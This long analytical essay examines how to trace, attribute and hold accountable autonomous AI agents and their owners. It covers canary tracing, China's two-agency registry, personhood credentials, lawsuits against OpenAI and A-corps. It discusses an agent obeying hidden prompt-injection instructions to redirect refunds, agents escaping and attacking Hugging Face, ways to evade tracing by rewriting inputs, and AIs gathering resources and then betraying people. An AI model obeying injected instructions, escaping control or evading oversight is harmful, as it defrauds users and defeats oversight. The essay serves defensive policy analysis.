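Now suppose the agent visits a price-comparison site where a criminal has hidden instructions for AI agents, and it obeys them by asking the supplier to send Nadia's refunds to a new bank account. The signature is still valid, because the request still comes from Nadia's agent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this kind of identification to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. The supplier refuses because Nadia's permission covers only a change of tariff.

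If Nadia had given the agent permission to "manage my energy account", the criminal's request might have passed the permission check as well. The supplier would then have had to rely on its own rule that a change of bank account needs fresh confirmation from the customer. Narrow permissions are therefore much safer than broad ones, though they require agents to interrupt their users more often.

The permission check also helps if a criminal steals the signing key of the company that runs the agent. The criminal could forge a request from that company but would still need a valid permission from Nadia.

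Nadia's permission can protect her only if the supplier can read and verify it. Casper and Mindermann describe credentials that show both which agent is acting and what its user has allowed it to do. Loosemore sees a new problem in turning a person's instructions into limits that another organisation can enforce, without revealing more about the person than necessary. Early schemes for payments have shown that this can be done for purchases, but he does not know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health care or housing.

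### Safeguards when an agent shows no identity

Nadia's agent might instead use her own browser, where she is already logged in. The supplier would then see an ordinary customer and have no agent signature or permission to check. Loosemore argues that a service should treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person clicked the button. The safest course is to apply limits to the action itself, whoever or whatever seems to be requesting it.

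A spending cap is the simplest limit on unidentified agents, but one actor can get around it by posing as many different ones. If a shop lets each new account spend $50, an agent with 1,000 accounts can spend $50,000. The shop could also cap the total for all new accounts, perhaps at $5,000 a day. This limits its losses, but a swarm could use up the total early in the day and leave nothing for honest new customers.

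Fresh confirmation works only if the request reaches a person. If the supplier sends a message to Nadia's phone and the agent controls the phone, the agent can answer for her. The supplier could call her or send a letter instead, which would be slower and more expensive. People who receive too many requests may also start to approve them without reading them, so it makes sense to save them for unusual or irreversible actions.

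Other actions can be made reversible. A bank could hold a large transfer to a new recipient for 24 hours so that the customer can cancel it. This protects the customer even if nobody finds out who requested the transfer, but only if the customer notices in time. Some actions, such as sending someone's medical records to a stranger, cannot be undone.

A deposit lets a seller penalise an agent without finding its owner. Ramil and colleagues include a version of this in their scheme, which commits collateral before an agent acts. The attribution term in the deterrence formula then drops out, because someone already holds the money:

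chance of detection × deposit > gain

Suppose an agent could gain $20 by cheating a seller, and the seller would notice half the time. Cheating would be unprofitable if the agent had to put down a deposit of more than $40 and lost it when caught. Tying up $40 for 30 days would cost an honest owner about 16 cents at an annual interest rate of 5%. Posing as many actors would not help a cheat, because each name would need its own deposit.

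For a fraud worth $10,000, however, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000, which many honest owners could not afford. A neutral party would also have to hold the money and settle disputes, or a dishonest seller could keep it. And a deposit can't deter an owner who is willing to lose the money to do damage.

Identity checks on large purchases of computing power would apply to the buyer, so they could work even if the agents showed no identity. A large swarm needs a lot of computing power, and there are far fewer big customers than agents. The founder of iLands said an average agent spends 23 cents a day. At that rate, 10,000 agents would cost about $69,000 a month. A rule requiring hosting companies and model vendors to verify the identity of anyone who spent more than $10,000 a month would therefore cover this swarm's owner.

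The same rule would miss a swarm of 1,000 agents, which would cost about $6,900 a month. The owner of the larger swarm could also split the bill among seven companies and stay below the limit at each. The companies could detect this only by comparing their customer records, and even then they would miss an owner who ran the agents on private hardware or hijacked computers.

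## Tracing owners without ending anonymity

Identity checks on the largest buyers of computing power would not affect most people, but a rule that every agent must identify its owner would affect everyone who uses one. A dissident might use an agent to collect reports of police violence. A customer might ask one to compare treatments for an embarrassing illness. A small firm might have one request quotes from suppliers, who could charge more if they knew which firm was asking and how badly it needed the goods.

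Full anonymity also has victims. If an agent takes a deposit for a flat that does not exist and nobody can find the agent's owner, the would-be tenant has no one to sue. Escrowed anonymity is meant to avoid both problems by keeping the owner anonymous to everyone except an authority that can reveal their identity through a defined legal process.

### Anonymous speech and anonymous computing

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball would make anonymity depend on what a person is doing. He would protect anonymous social media accounts, because he thinks a society without anonymous speech does not really have freedom of expression. He would not let anyone anonymously rent large-scale computing power from a company such as Amazon Web Services, or anonymously order synthetic genetic material.

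This line is practical because most speech needs little computing. At the 23 cents a day that an average iLands agent spent, a dissident's agent would cost about $7 a month, far too little to count as large-scale. The line is less clear when a swarm's purpose is to speak, as when 10,000 agents post political opinions. Ball's rule would reveal their owner to the company that rents out the computers, but not to readers. A government that wanted to know who was behind the posts might seek that company's customer records.

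Ball wants much less anonymity in transactions. He thinks that when an agent orders a product or contacts a business, everyone involved should be able to see whose agent it is. That would expose customers and small firms. His plan also requires a unique identifier for every person who uses agents, and a later government could demand that identifier from people who only want to speak. Ball thinks a system led by the US government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

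### Tracing an agent by what it reads

To close the attribution gap between victims and vendors, Chocron and colleagues propose a method that leaves owners anonymous until someone reports harm. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal (a "canary") into something the agent will read. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the vendor's logs.

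The simplest canary is a unique code. If a faulty agent keeps sending complaints to a shop, the shop could include an invented reference number in its reply, and the model's vendor could look for the session that received it. This works if the owner isn't hiding, but an owner who is can destroy the code by having software reword every message before the model sees it.

The authority traces those owners using a combination of traits that survive rewording, such as a topic, a mood or a habit of speech. Suppose a scam agent is messaging a pensioner named Ruth, and the police take over her side of the conversation.

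1. The police draw up a list of traits that would seem natural in Ruth's messages. They choose five at random, keep the choice secret and write messages that show all five.
2. They note when the agent read the messages. They then send the five traits, and a short period around that time, to each vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor uses software to check every session that was active in that period and count how many of the five traits it contains.
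4. The vendor lists the sessions with enough matches, putting the closest first. It can then warn the owner, slow down or suspend the account, or give the police information for an investigation or court case.

Many people sound impatient in their messages, but far fewer would show the same combination of traits within the same few minutes. The police do not see unrelated sessions, and owners do not have to register in advance. If the harm was accidental, the vendor can warn the owner without identifying them to the police.

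### How often the search finds the right session

Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in tests using conversations and hacking exercises, as long as the owner did not filter what the agent read. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting a code to the model, because many agents strip or summarise pages first. Even when another AI had extracted the text, well-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

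The researchers then tested combinations of five traits in simulated conversations, web pages and exercises in which an agent had to break into a website. The table shows how often the search found the right session and how often it matched an unrelated one.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Right session found | Unrelated sessions matched | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting |
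|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken matches. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active when the scam agent read Ruth's messages, a 1.5% error rate would put about 150 of them on the vendor's list. A stricter search that required six of nine traits to match would cut that to about 20, but it would find the right conversation only 79% of the time. The list is therefore a starting point for an investigation, since suspending every account on it would punish many innocent customers.

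If the police could keep the scam agent talking, they could run a second search later with different traits and look for accounts that matched both times. At the 1.5% error rate, only two or three of the 10,000 accounts would match twice by chance. This assumes the errors are independent, which is optimistic because a customer whose sessions contain many common traits is more likely to match both times.

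These results come from artificial conditions. A small language model wrote the conversations, and the hacking exercises used one purpose-built agent on 15 challenges. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the extra text may explain some of the success. A trial on a vendor's own logs would be more convincing.

### Why evasion costs the agent performance

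An owner can evade the search by changing or discarding what the agent reads before it reaches the model. But the authority chooses traits that matter to the agent's task, so hiding them from the model makes the agent worse at it. For example, a scam agent that cannot detect whether its victim is worried or in a hurry will be less persuasive.

The experiments support this in part. When the authority planted nine traits in a conversation, targeted rewriting lowered the search's success rate from 100% to 84.7%. It also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, so a scammer would lose a lot of useful detail. In one version of the hacking exercises, rewriting reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%, and in another from 31% to 9%.

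The owner could instead have the agent ignore any message that might contain a canary. Since the owner doesn't know which traits the authority chose, the agent would have to ignore every message with a suspicious number of traits from the whole list. In the strict nine-trait test, the agent would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations, and a scammer who lost that many potential victims would make much less money.

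The 19.2% figure is the weak point, because targeted rewriting defeated most five-trait searches of conversations. Chocron and colleagues did not measure how much this evasion would harm the agent, and a scammer might accept that harm.

### What canary tracing misses and whom it could expose

The method misses agents on private hardware, and it works only if the authority can get content in front of the agent. This is easy if the agent answers messages. If the agent only visits websites it chooses, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it does not implicate anyone else.

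The search could also fail if an owner uses several vendors, as Rathbun's did, because each vendor might see too few of the traits for a match.

Canary tracing could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A government could put a distinctive phrase in an article about a banned protest, then ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and record them for audits. These rules would help where courts can reject a request, but the request might be legal in a country where reading about the protest is a crime.

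### Two agencies that each know half

Canary tracing starts after an incident, whereas in a Chinese system owners register in advance. The businesses their agents deal with do not learn the owners' identities. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides the information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, knows who an owner is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center (SIC), part of the state planning system, knows which agents belong to the same owner but not who the owner is.

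Suppose a shopkeeper named Mei wants to register an agent that orders stock.

1. Mei opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service verifies her identity, including by checking her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number and confirms that it belongs to a real person. It does not send her name. Any other organisation that asks about Mei gets a different number.
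3. Mei installs SIC's software on her own computer and links the agent to her registration. SIC gives the agent a credential showing that a verified person stands behind it.
4. When the agent contacts a supplier that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on that credential. The supplier checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

If the agent later defrauds the supplier, the supplier still cannot look up Mei's name. It has to persuade a legal authority to act. The authority orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is, so only the authority ever has both pieces of information.

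The ministry holds the owners' names and SIC holds the agent records, so a thief would have to break into both to get what a single database would expose in one breach. The system could also cover agents that canary tracing misses, because Mei registers the agent itself, whether or not a vendor runs its model.

But registration is voluntary, so a criminal can choose not to register. Businesses can refuse unregistered agents, but the system cannot trace harm done where nobody checks registration. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had no reason to present a credential.

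### Four conceptions of accountability

He and colleagues distinguish four conceptions of accountability. The tenant who paid a deposit for a flat that does not exist shows how they differ:

- **Transparency:** operators or the public can watch what agents do. The tenant could read every message the agent ever sent and still have nobody to sue.
- **Reputation:** agents have a public record. Bad reviews would warn the next tenant but would not return the deposit.
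- **Prevention:** rules and technical limits block harmful acts in advance. A platform could hold payments to new landlords, but some frauds would still get through.
- **Attribution:** a reliable legal path leads from the act to a particular person or company. A court could find the owner and order repayment.

He and colleagues value all four but argue that only attribution has legal force. This is a little too strong, because a deposit that the agent's owner had left with the platform could repay the tenant without revealing anyone's name. But when a fraud is larger than the deposit, the victim needs someone to sue.

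Attribution also weakens the other three in this system. Mei's suppliers cannot tell whether two separately registered agents are both hers. If one of them bans her agent for cheating, she can register another and come back with a clean record. SIC can cut off all of her agents at once without learning who she is, but procedure allows this only when an authorised government agency asks. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which agencies may ask or how an owner could appeal.

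Victims also depend on officials being willing to act. If the authority pursues only large frauds, a tenant who loses a deposit of a few hundred euros gets nothing, even though it could trace the culprit.

### Protection by institutions rather than mathematics

He and colleagues admit that the division between the agencies is institutional, not cryptographic. No technical control blocks an improper request. The Chinese state can lawfully compel both agencies, and the design slows and records this but does not prevent it.

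The division offers more protection when the agencies decide independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of giving in to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that both give in is 0.25%. If one superior can order both to comply, the chance is close to 5%, so the second agency adds almost no protection.

Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency can log its own step, but no auditor can currently combine the two logs, because an auditor who could would also be able to identify owners. The owner receives no notice, and neither agency learns that someone has connected a person to an agent, since each has handled only a reference number. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, published statistics on traces and regular reviews of when tracing is allowed. They warn that a power meant for serious crime can spread to minor offences and routine surveillance.

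A cryptographic alternative would divide the ability to identify owners among several key holders, so that, for example, at least three of five would have to cooperate. Two corrupt key holders could then not identify an owner by themselves, even under orders. He and colleagues concede that this resists abuse better than their system. They object that managing the keys for a whole country would be difficult, that an honest investigation could fail if too many key holders were unavailable, and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. The last objection is the most serious, because five officials who answer to the same government may not be independent of one another.

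The system has other weaknesses that no division of records would fix. A fraudster can pay someone else to pass the face check. That person can then register any number of agents, and a trace will lead to them instead of the fraudster. SIC can see everything registered under one reference number, so it has a profile of each owner's agents, missing only the owner's name. Businesses can share what they know about an agent because its address is the same everywhere. If the agent books appointments for one household, the bookings may reveal whose it is.

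### Who wrote the account, and whether the system launched

Yifan He and colleagues are insiders. He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The others work for SIC, for the registry that issues the agents' addresses, or for the body that verifies companies. Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system. The paper's admissions of weakness are more credible than its praise, because its authors had little to gain from listing so many weaknesses.

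They wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. Searches found no report of the launch, but that does not show that it was cancelled or delayed. He and his colleagues have promised to publish the number of traces if the government permits it. They also said they would not treat a count of zero as proof of success, because it could mean either that the system deterred misuse or that hardly anyone was using it.

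Two other Chinese projects are easy to confuse with the two-agency system, but neither is evidence that it is running. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began a trial of its own agent identity network in Xiamen on September 18, after an earlier trial in Beijing, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). China also has new national standards for connecting agents, and Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that a first batch of more than 2,000 agents received identity codes in July.

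### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A personhood credential proves that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing who. Like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, it depends on an issuer that gives each person only one. The person's device can prove to a website that it holds a valid credential, and produce a code that is always the same on that website but different on every other site. The website can use the code to refuse a second account from the same person, but it cannot look up their name or recognise them elsewhere.

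This fits the kind of speech Ball wants to protect. He suggests that readers could know that a human created an account without knowing who. But the human could still let an agent write the posts, so the credential would not prove that a person wrote them.

Personhood credentials are much better than China's system at exposing fabricated crowds. If Mei registered 1,000 agents separately, a business would see 1,000 agents with verified owners and no sign that one person owned them all. A website that allowed one account per personhood credential would let her open only one account.

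She could rent other people's credentials, but that would be expensive. At the prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found for fake accounts on X, 1,000 accounts would cost about €13. If people charged €20 per credential, renting enough for 1,000 accounts would cost €20,000. That would deter many pranksters and small fraudsters, but not a government.

A personhood credential does not help someone who needs to know whom to sue. The website could ban the account used to take the tenant's deposit and stop its owner from opening another, but the owner would keep the money. If the issuer kept a sealed record of each holder's name that a court could open, the credential would become another form of escrowed anonymity, with the same risk of abuse.

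Small technical choices can undermine anonymity. European Union law forbids the issuers of its digital identity wallets from tracking, without permission, how people use them. But He and colleagues point out that, under the current technical plans, a credential carries the same signature every time someone presents it. If a website shared that signature with the issuer, the issuer could recognise whose it was.

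### Who has to be trusted

Every design requires people to trust somebody, and each misses different agents.

| Design | Who can learn the owner's name | What people have to trust | Which agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name in every request | Everyone the agent contacts | Businesses will not misuse the name | Agents whose owners refuse to take part |
| Canary tracing | The vendor, and the authority if the vendor tells it | The vendor will search honestly and refuse improper requests | Agents on private hardware, or ones the authority cannot reach |
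| Records divided between two agencies | A legal authority that can compel both | The agencies and courts will resist abuse | Unregistered agents |
| Keys divided among several holders | Any group with enough keys | Enough of the holders are independent | Unregistered agents |
| Personhood credentials | Nobody, unless the issuer keeps records that link names to accounts | The issuer will give each person only one | Agents on services that do not ask for a credential |

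He and colleagues suggest choosing between designs according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They favour giving the records to the state and keeping them from businesses if companies are the greater threat, and credentials that people hold themselves if the state is. They advise against building an escrow system at all if courts cannot restrain the state. They decline to say whether courts in China can do so, calling it a legal question outside their expertise. This omission is important because the whole case for the system depends on the answer.

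The test is also hard to apply within one country. A shopkeeper may worry mainly about suppliers and platforms, while a journalist in the same city worries about the police. A voluntary system can serve both, as long as the journalist can get by without registering. If most businesses refuse unregistered agents, the journalist will have to register or stop using an agent for much of daily life.

### Across borders

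Suppose an owner in Brazil uses an American vendor's model to defraud someone in Germany. With canary tracing, the German police could plant the signal, but the American vendor would have to recognise them as a legitimate authority and agree to search for it. If the vendor found the account, the police might still need a court order in the United States to get the customer's details, and help from Brazil to recover the money. A vendor that accepted requests from every government would also receive requests from governments trying to find their critics.

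China's system works only within China, because no agreement yet exists for other countries to recognise its agent identities. He and colleagues argue that a country whose courts restrain the state should not answer tracing requests from one whose courts do not, unless the request goes through an equally fair legal process. They predict that trade between agents will split between these two groups of countries, which they say can be checked against future recognition agreements.

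Personhood credentials would work across borders more easily, since a website does not need a foreign court's help to check one. But the website would have to decide which issuers to trust. A government running an influence campaign could issue a million credentials to people who do not exist. If the website then rejected all of that country's credentials, it would also shut out the country's dissidents.

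## Liability for owners and legal standing for agents

Even after investigators trace an agent to its owner, the victim needs a legal ground for making the owner pay. Take the price-monitoring agent whose faulty settings overwhelmed an online shop. Suppose its owner could have foreseen a 2% chance of such a failure, which would cost the shop $10,000. The expected harm is $200.

Under negligence law, the shop has to prove that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. One traditional test in American courts compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $50 limit on the agent's requests would have prevented the failure, the owner was careless to leave it out and owes the shop $10,000. If the only effective precaution was to pay someone $1,000 to watch the agent, the owner was not careless and the shop bears the loss.

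Under strict liability, the owner pays in both cases. The shop doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the agent, which may be impossible even for experts. Owners also have a reason to use fewer risky agents and to take more care with each one. But owners who did everything right have to pay too, and some may give up useful agents. Strict liability compensates victims for harms that no reasonable owner could have prevented, if the owner has the money, but it cannot make owners prevent harms they could not foresee.

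Victims may also sue a developer, though it may be unclear which one. An agent may combine one company's model with a second company's additional training and a third company's data, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out, so each company can blame the other two.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists "DOES 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state has not yet identified. A victim could begin a case against an agent's unidentified owner in the same way, but could not collect money until a real name replaced the placeholder.

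Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The state relies on neither negligence nor strict liability.

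The state's lawyers argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". They say OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, OpenAI will find it hard to defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply could weaken OpenAI's defence, because a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

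The financial penalties might be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could prevent more harm than the fines, but only if the court can find and supervise the defendant.

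Florida pleaded negligence and strict liability in a June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. An executive who could lose their own money has a stronger reason to be careful than one whose company would pay.

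### What the frontier-AI laws require

Three states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

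These laws should reveal more about how large developers manage risk, but they bind companies that regulators can already identify. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no comparable duties, and neither does an agent whose owner nobody can find. A 72-hour deadline also does little for a victim while the developer does not know that the agents are its own. Arbel and colleagues also point out that SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, but does not specify who or what has evaded control when the model runs as millions of copies.

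### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to give courts something to penalise even when they cannot tell the AIs apart. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own it and AIs would manage it. For example, you might set up "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" so that Claude can look after your home internet.

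1. You register the A-corp and disclose that you own it. If you sell it, the sale takes effect only when the registry records the new owner.
2. You give Claude the master key, a digital certificate that lets it act for the A-corp.
3. Claude starts several copies and gives each a token with limited powers. One copy can inspect your network settings but not change them, while another can spend up to $100.
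4. When that second copy tries to buy something, the seller checks its token against the public registry. A purchase of $150 would fail, much as a credit card fails when it exceeds its limit.
5. If the A-corp breaks a contract or harms someone, the victim can sue it, and a court can seize its assets.

Every act signed with the A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot plead that one of its AIs exceeded its instructions, because the law recognises no unit smaller than the A-corp. Investigators can trace a token to the master key, and then to its owner. The legal step is smaller than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software.

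Arbel and colleagues are less clear about who could look up an owner's name. They write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans, but also that a seller need not learn who the owner is unless an investigator requires it. A public register of owners would expose every customer, while a sealed one would be a form of escrowed anonymity, with the dangers of giving an authority the power to open it.

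Owners would usually lose no more than they had put into the A-corp. If an A-corp held $1,000 and caused $50,000 of damage, the victim might recover only $1,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay the rest, for instance if they gave the company too little money or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also remain liable for harm they ordered or carelessly caused. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, though they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

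The protection for victims may be weaker than they suggest. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that they cite, a pedestrian injured by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. An owner of AI agents could divide a risky business in the same way, with far less paperwork. Requiring enough capital or insurance before an agent starts work would protect victims better than a lawsuit afterwards.

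### Would AIs sort themselves into stable units?

So far, the A-corp mainly provides thin identity, a link to a human. Arbel and colleagues also claim it would produce thick identity, a stable unit with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out what those goals are. Their argument has four steps, and each is open to doubt.

The case for holding agents liable starts from the premise that every agent needs resources. An AI with no computing power cannot run, and one with more can run larger swarms and think for longer, so anyone who can take its resources has leverage over it. This is convincing for an agent that has to operate for years, but weaker for one that can finish a harmful task in an afternoon, because that agent no longer needs the money by the time a court seizes it. The threat of seizure also works only if agents are careful with money, and those in *Agent Money Benchmark*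 often were not.

The next step in the argument is that AIs would hold these resources through A-corps. But the assets ultimately belong to the human owner, who can take them out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that an owner might let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary, if the business was doing well. Without such an arrangement, a fine might hurt the owner without depriving the AI of anything it cares about. The argument also requires that AIs have no other way to get computing power, which is not true if they can hijack other people's machines.

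The next claim is that an AI with the master key would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, giving the other copy full control of the money would be foolish. It might let the Copenhagen copy research taxis to the airport and trust it with more if that went well, much as human founders do with new employees.

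An AI that doesn't mind who achieves its goal could freely share the key to the A-corp's money with exact copies of itself. An AI that wants to achieve the goal itself would keep the key, because each copy would want to spend the money on its own success. Which AIs belong to the A-corp would therefore depend on their goals, which outsiders cannot see.

This solves part of the problem of the 100 copies that each held $500. If they shared a goal, they could pool their $50,000 in one A-corp, and a court could seize all of it after a single copy committed fraud. If each cared only about its own task, they would have reason to stay in separate A-corps, so a fine would not reach the innocent ones. But copies that share a goal could also choose separate A-corps to limit their losses. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and that AT&T has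 not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The fees would have to be high enough to outweigh the protection of splitting up.

The claim also requires AIs to be good at judging whom to trust. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often trusted strangers, though they might have been more careful if they had had an A-corp to lose. Arbel and colleagues admit that AIs may misjudge their own goals and those of others.

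The last step is meant to correct such mistakes through selection. An A-corp whose managers fight over its money will run out and be unable to buy the computing power to run them. Over time, the survivors should be those whose AIs work toward compatible goals. But markets reward profit, which can come from crime as well as from good management. Suppose lawful A-corps grow by 5% a year, while fraudulent ones grow by 10% unless a court catches them and takes everything. If courts catch 2% of the fraudulent ones each year, the group's total assets still grow by about 7.8%, so fraud spreads. Courts would have to catch more than about 4.5% a year for lawful A-corps to grow faster. If attribution is poor, selection could produce A-corps whose AIs work together very well to commit crimes.

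A human owner can also keep a badly run A-corp alive by adding money. Selection works only after some A-corps have failed, which may harm their customers and victims. The proposal would probably produce more stable units than today's loose collections of agents, but it gives no reason to expect that every surviving A-corp would have a single set of goals.

### Human-like assumptions, betrayal and oligarchy

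Arbel and colleagues say their argument about penalties concerns only behaviour, in reply to the possible objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. They point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change direction to move toward nutrients and away from toxins. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal incentives. Their reply shows that penalties can work without feelings, but the models must also respond reliably when nobody has set up the choice for them, and a demonstration cannot establish that they do.

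A more serious worry is that an AI could use an A-corp to gather resources, behaving well until it was powerful enough to betray people. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would make them visible to courts, which could confiscate them. A lawful way to get rich would also make crime less attractive, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have a reason to help stop a traitor. These safeguards work only while the traitor is weaker than the courts and its rivals, because an AI that expected to defeat them all would have little reason to care about future trade. Relying on other A-corps is also a form of Brin's reciprocal accountability, so it too requires rivals of comparable power and risks AIs siding with one another.

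If A-corps succeed, AIs could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation may otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could keep AIs out of critical industries or tie an A-corp's maximum size to its record. These options assume that governments would remain willing to use them. Ordinary companies already lobby against taxes and regulation, and A-corps might do so more cheaply and persistently.

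The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as an opponent, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects such businesses to be useful mainly for crime. He also fears they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues would counter this by controlling access to what the businesses need, such as American customers and computing power. That could restrain an A-corp that does business in the United States, but not one that can get what it needs elsewhere.

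### Admitting agents that have no owner

Every A-corp needs an identifiable human owner, so a self-sovereign agent could not lawfully have an A-corp unless somebody agreed to own it. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, would let such agents into the legal economy without an owner, each with a permanent identifier. Those that obeyed the law could trade, while those that committed crimes would be blacklisted, lose access to legitimate businesses and have their assets frozen.

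Ball would still deny ownerless agents some rights, and he generally wants to make it difficult for them to affect the physical world. He does not want such agents to buy up all the houses on his street and bulldoze them. Any sufficiently capable agent might be able to drive a bulldozer over the internet, but only one connected to a responsible human would have permission.

He considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, though he does not welcome them. Some people, including a few with considerable resources, have told him they intend to release swarms of them. If they do, a blacklist would at least give the agents a reason to behave, since a blacklisted agent could lose its lawful access to customers and computing power.

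Opponents could reply that legal admission would encourage such releases. A creator could launch a swarm, note that the law allows ownerless agents, and disclaim responsibility for whatever it did next. Admission would be much safer if creators remained liable for releasing agents carelessly, even after giving up control. Ball himself thinks deliberate release may one day count as a crime.

In a thought experiment, Ball considers blacklisting an entire model family, such as every self-sovereign agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because one agent committed a crime. He expects AIs to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, so the threat of collective punishment would encourage them to make future versions of themselves behave well. He adds that the threshold would probably have to be much higher than one crime.

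If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a crime, a family of 10,000 agents has about a 63% chance of containing at least one criminal, and a family of 100,000 is almost certain to contain one. A threshold of one crime would therefore penalize models for being widely used. A rival could also destroy a competitor's whole family by getting one of its agents to break the law.

A limit on the crime rate, such as one criminal per 1,000 agents, would treat large and small families more fairly. But regulators would have to know how many agents there were, and someone could lower the apparent rate by registering thousands of idle ones. An individual agent would also have little reason to obey the law for its family's sake, because in a family of 10,000 its crime would hardly change the rate and it would keep all the proceeds. Collective punishment could influence the AIs that design a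 new model, since their choices affect every copy, but it would do much less to deter each copy from crime.

Blacklisting individual agents avoids punishing the innocent but is easier to evade, because a blacklisted agent can start a copy under a new identifier. Both versions also depend on businesses to enforce the list. An agent that runs on hijacked computers, holds cryptocurrency and deals with other criminals has little need for legitimate businesses, and nobody can freeze its wallet without the key. The list could still make stolen money harder to spend, since the agent would eventually have to find a seller willing to ignore the list.

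### Arresting an AI like a ship

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask what legal personhood is for. They treat it as a bundle of obligations, both those an entity owes to others and those others owe to it. Society can give different entities different parts of the bundle. An AI could have the power to make contracts and a duty to pay for damage without having a right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. But it would need an "address", a stable identity through which others can contact it and impose consequences.

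Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. Courts therefore allow victims to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software.

One option is to require every AI to have a human sponsor, but this would fail when the sponsor died or could not be found. Some AIs left without a sponsor might still be useful. For example, businesses might rely on one to settle disputes long after its sponsor had died. Shutting it down would harm people who had done nothing wrong, but leaving it running would mean that nobody answered for its mistakes.

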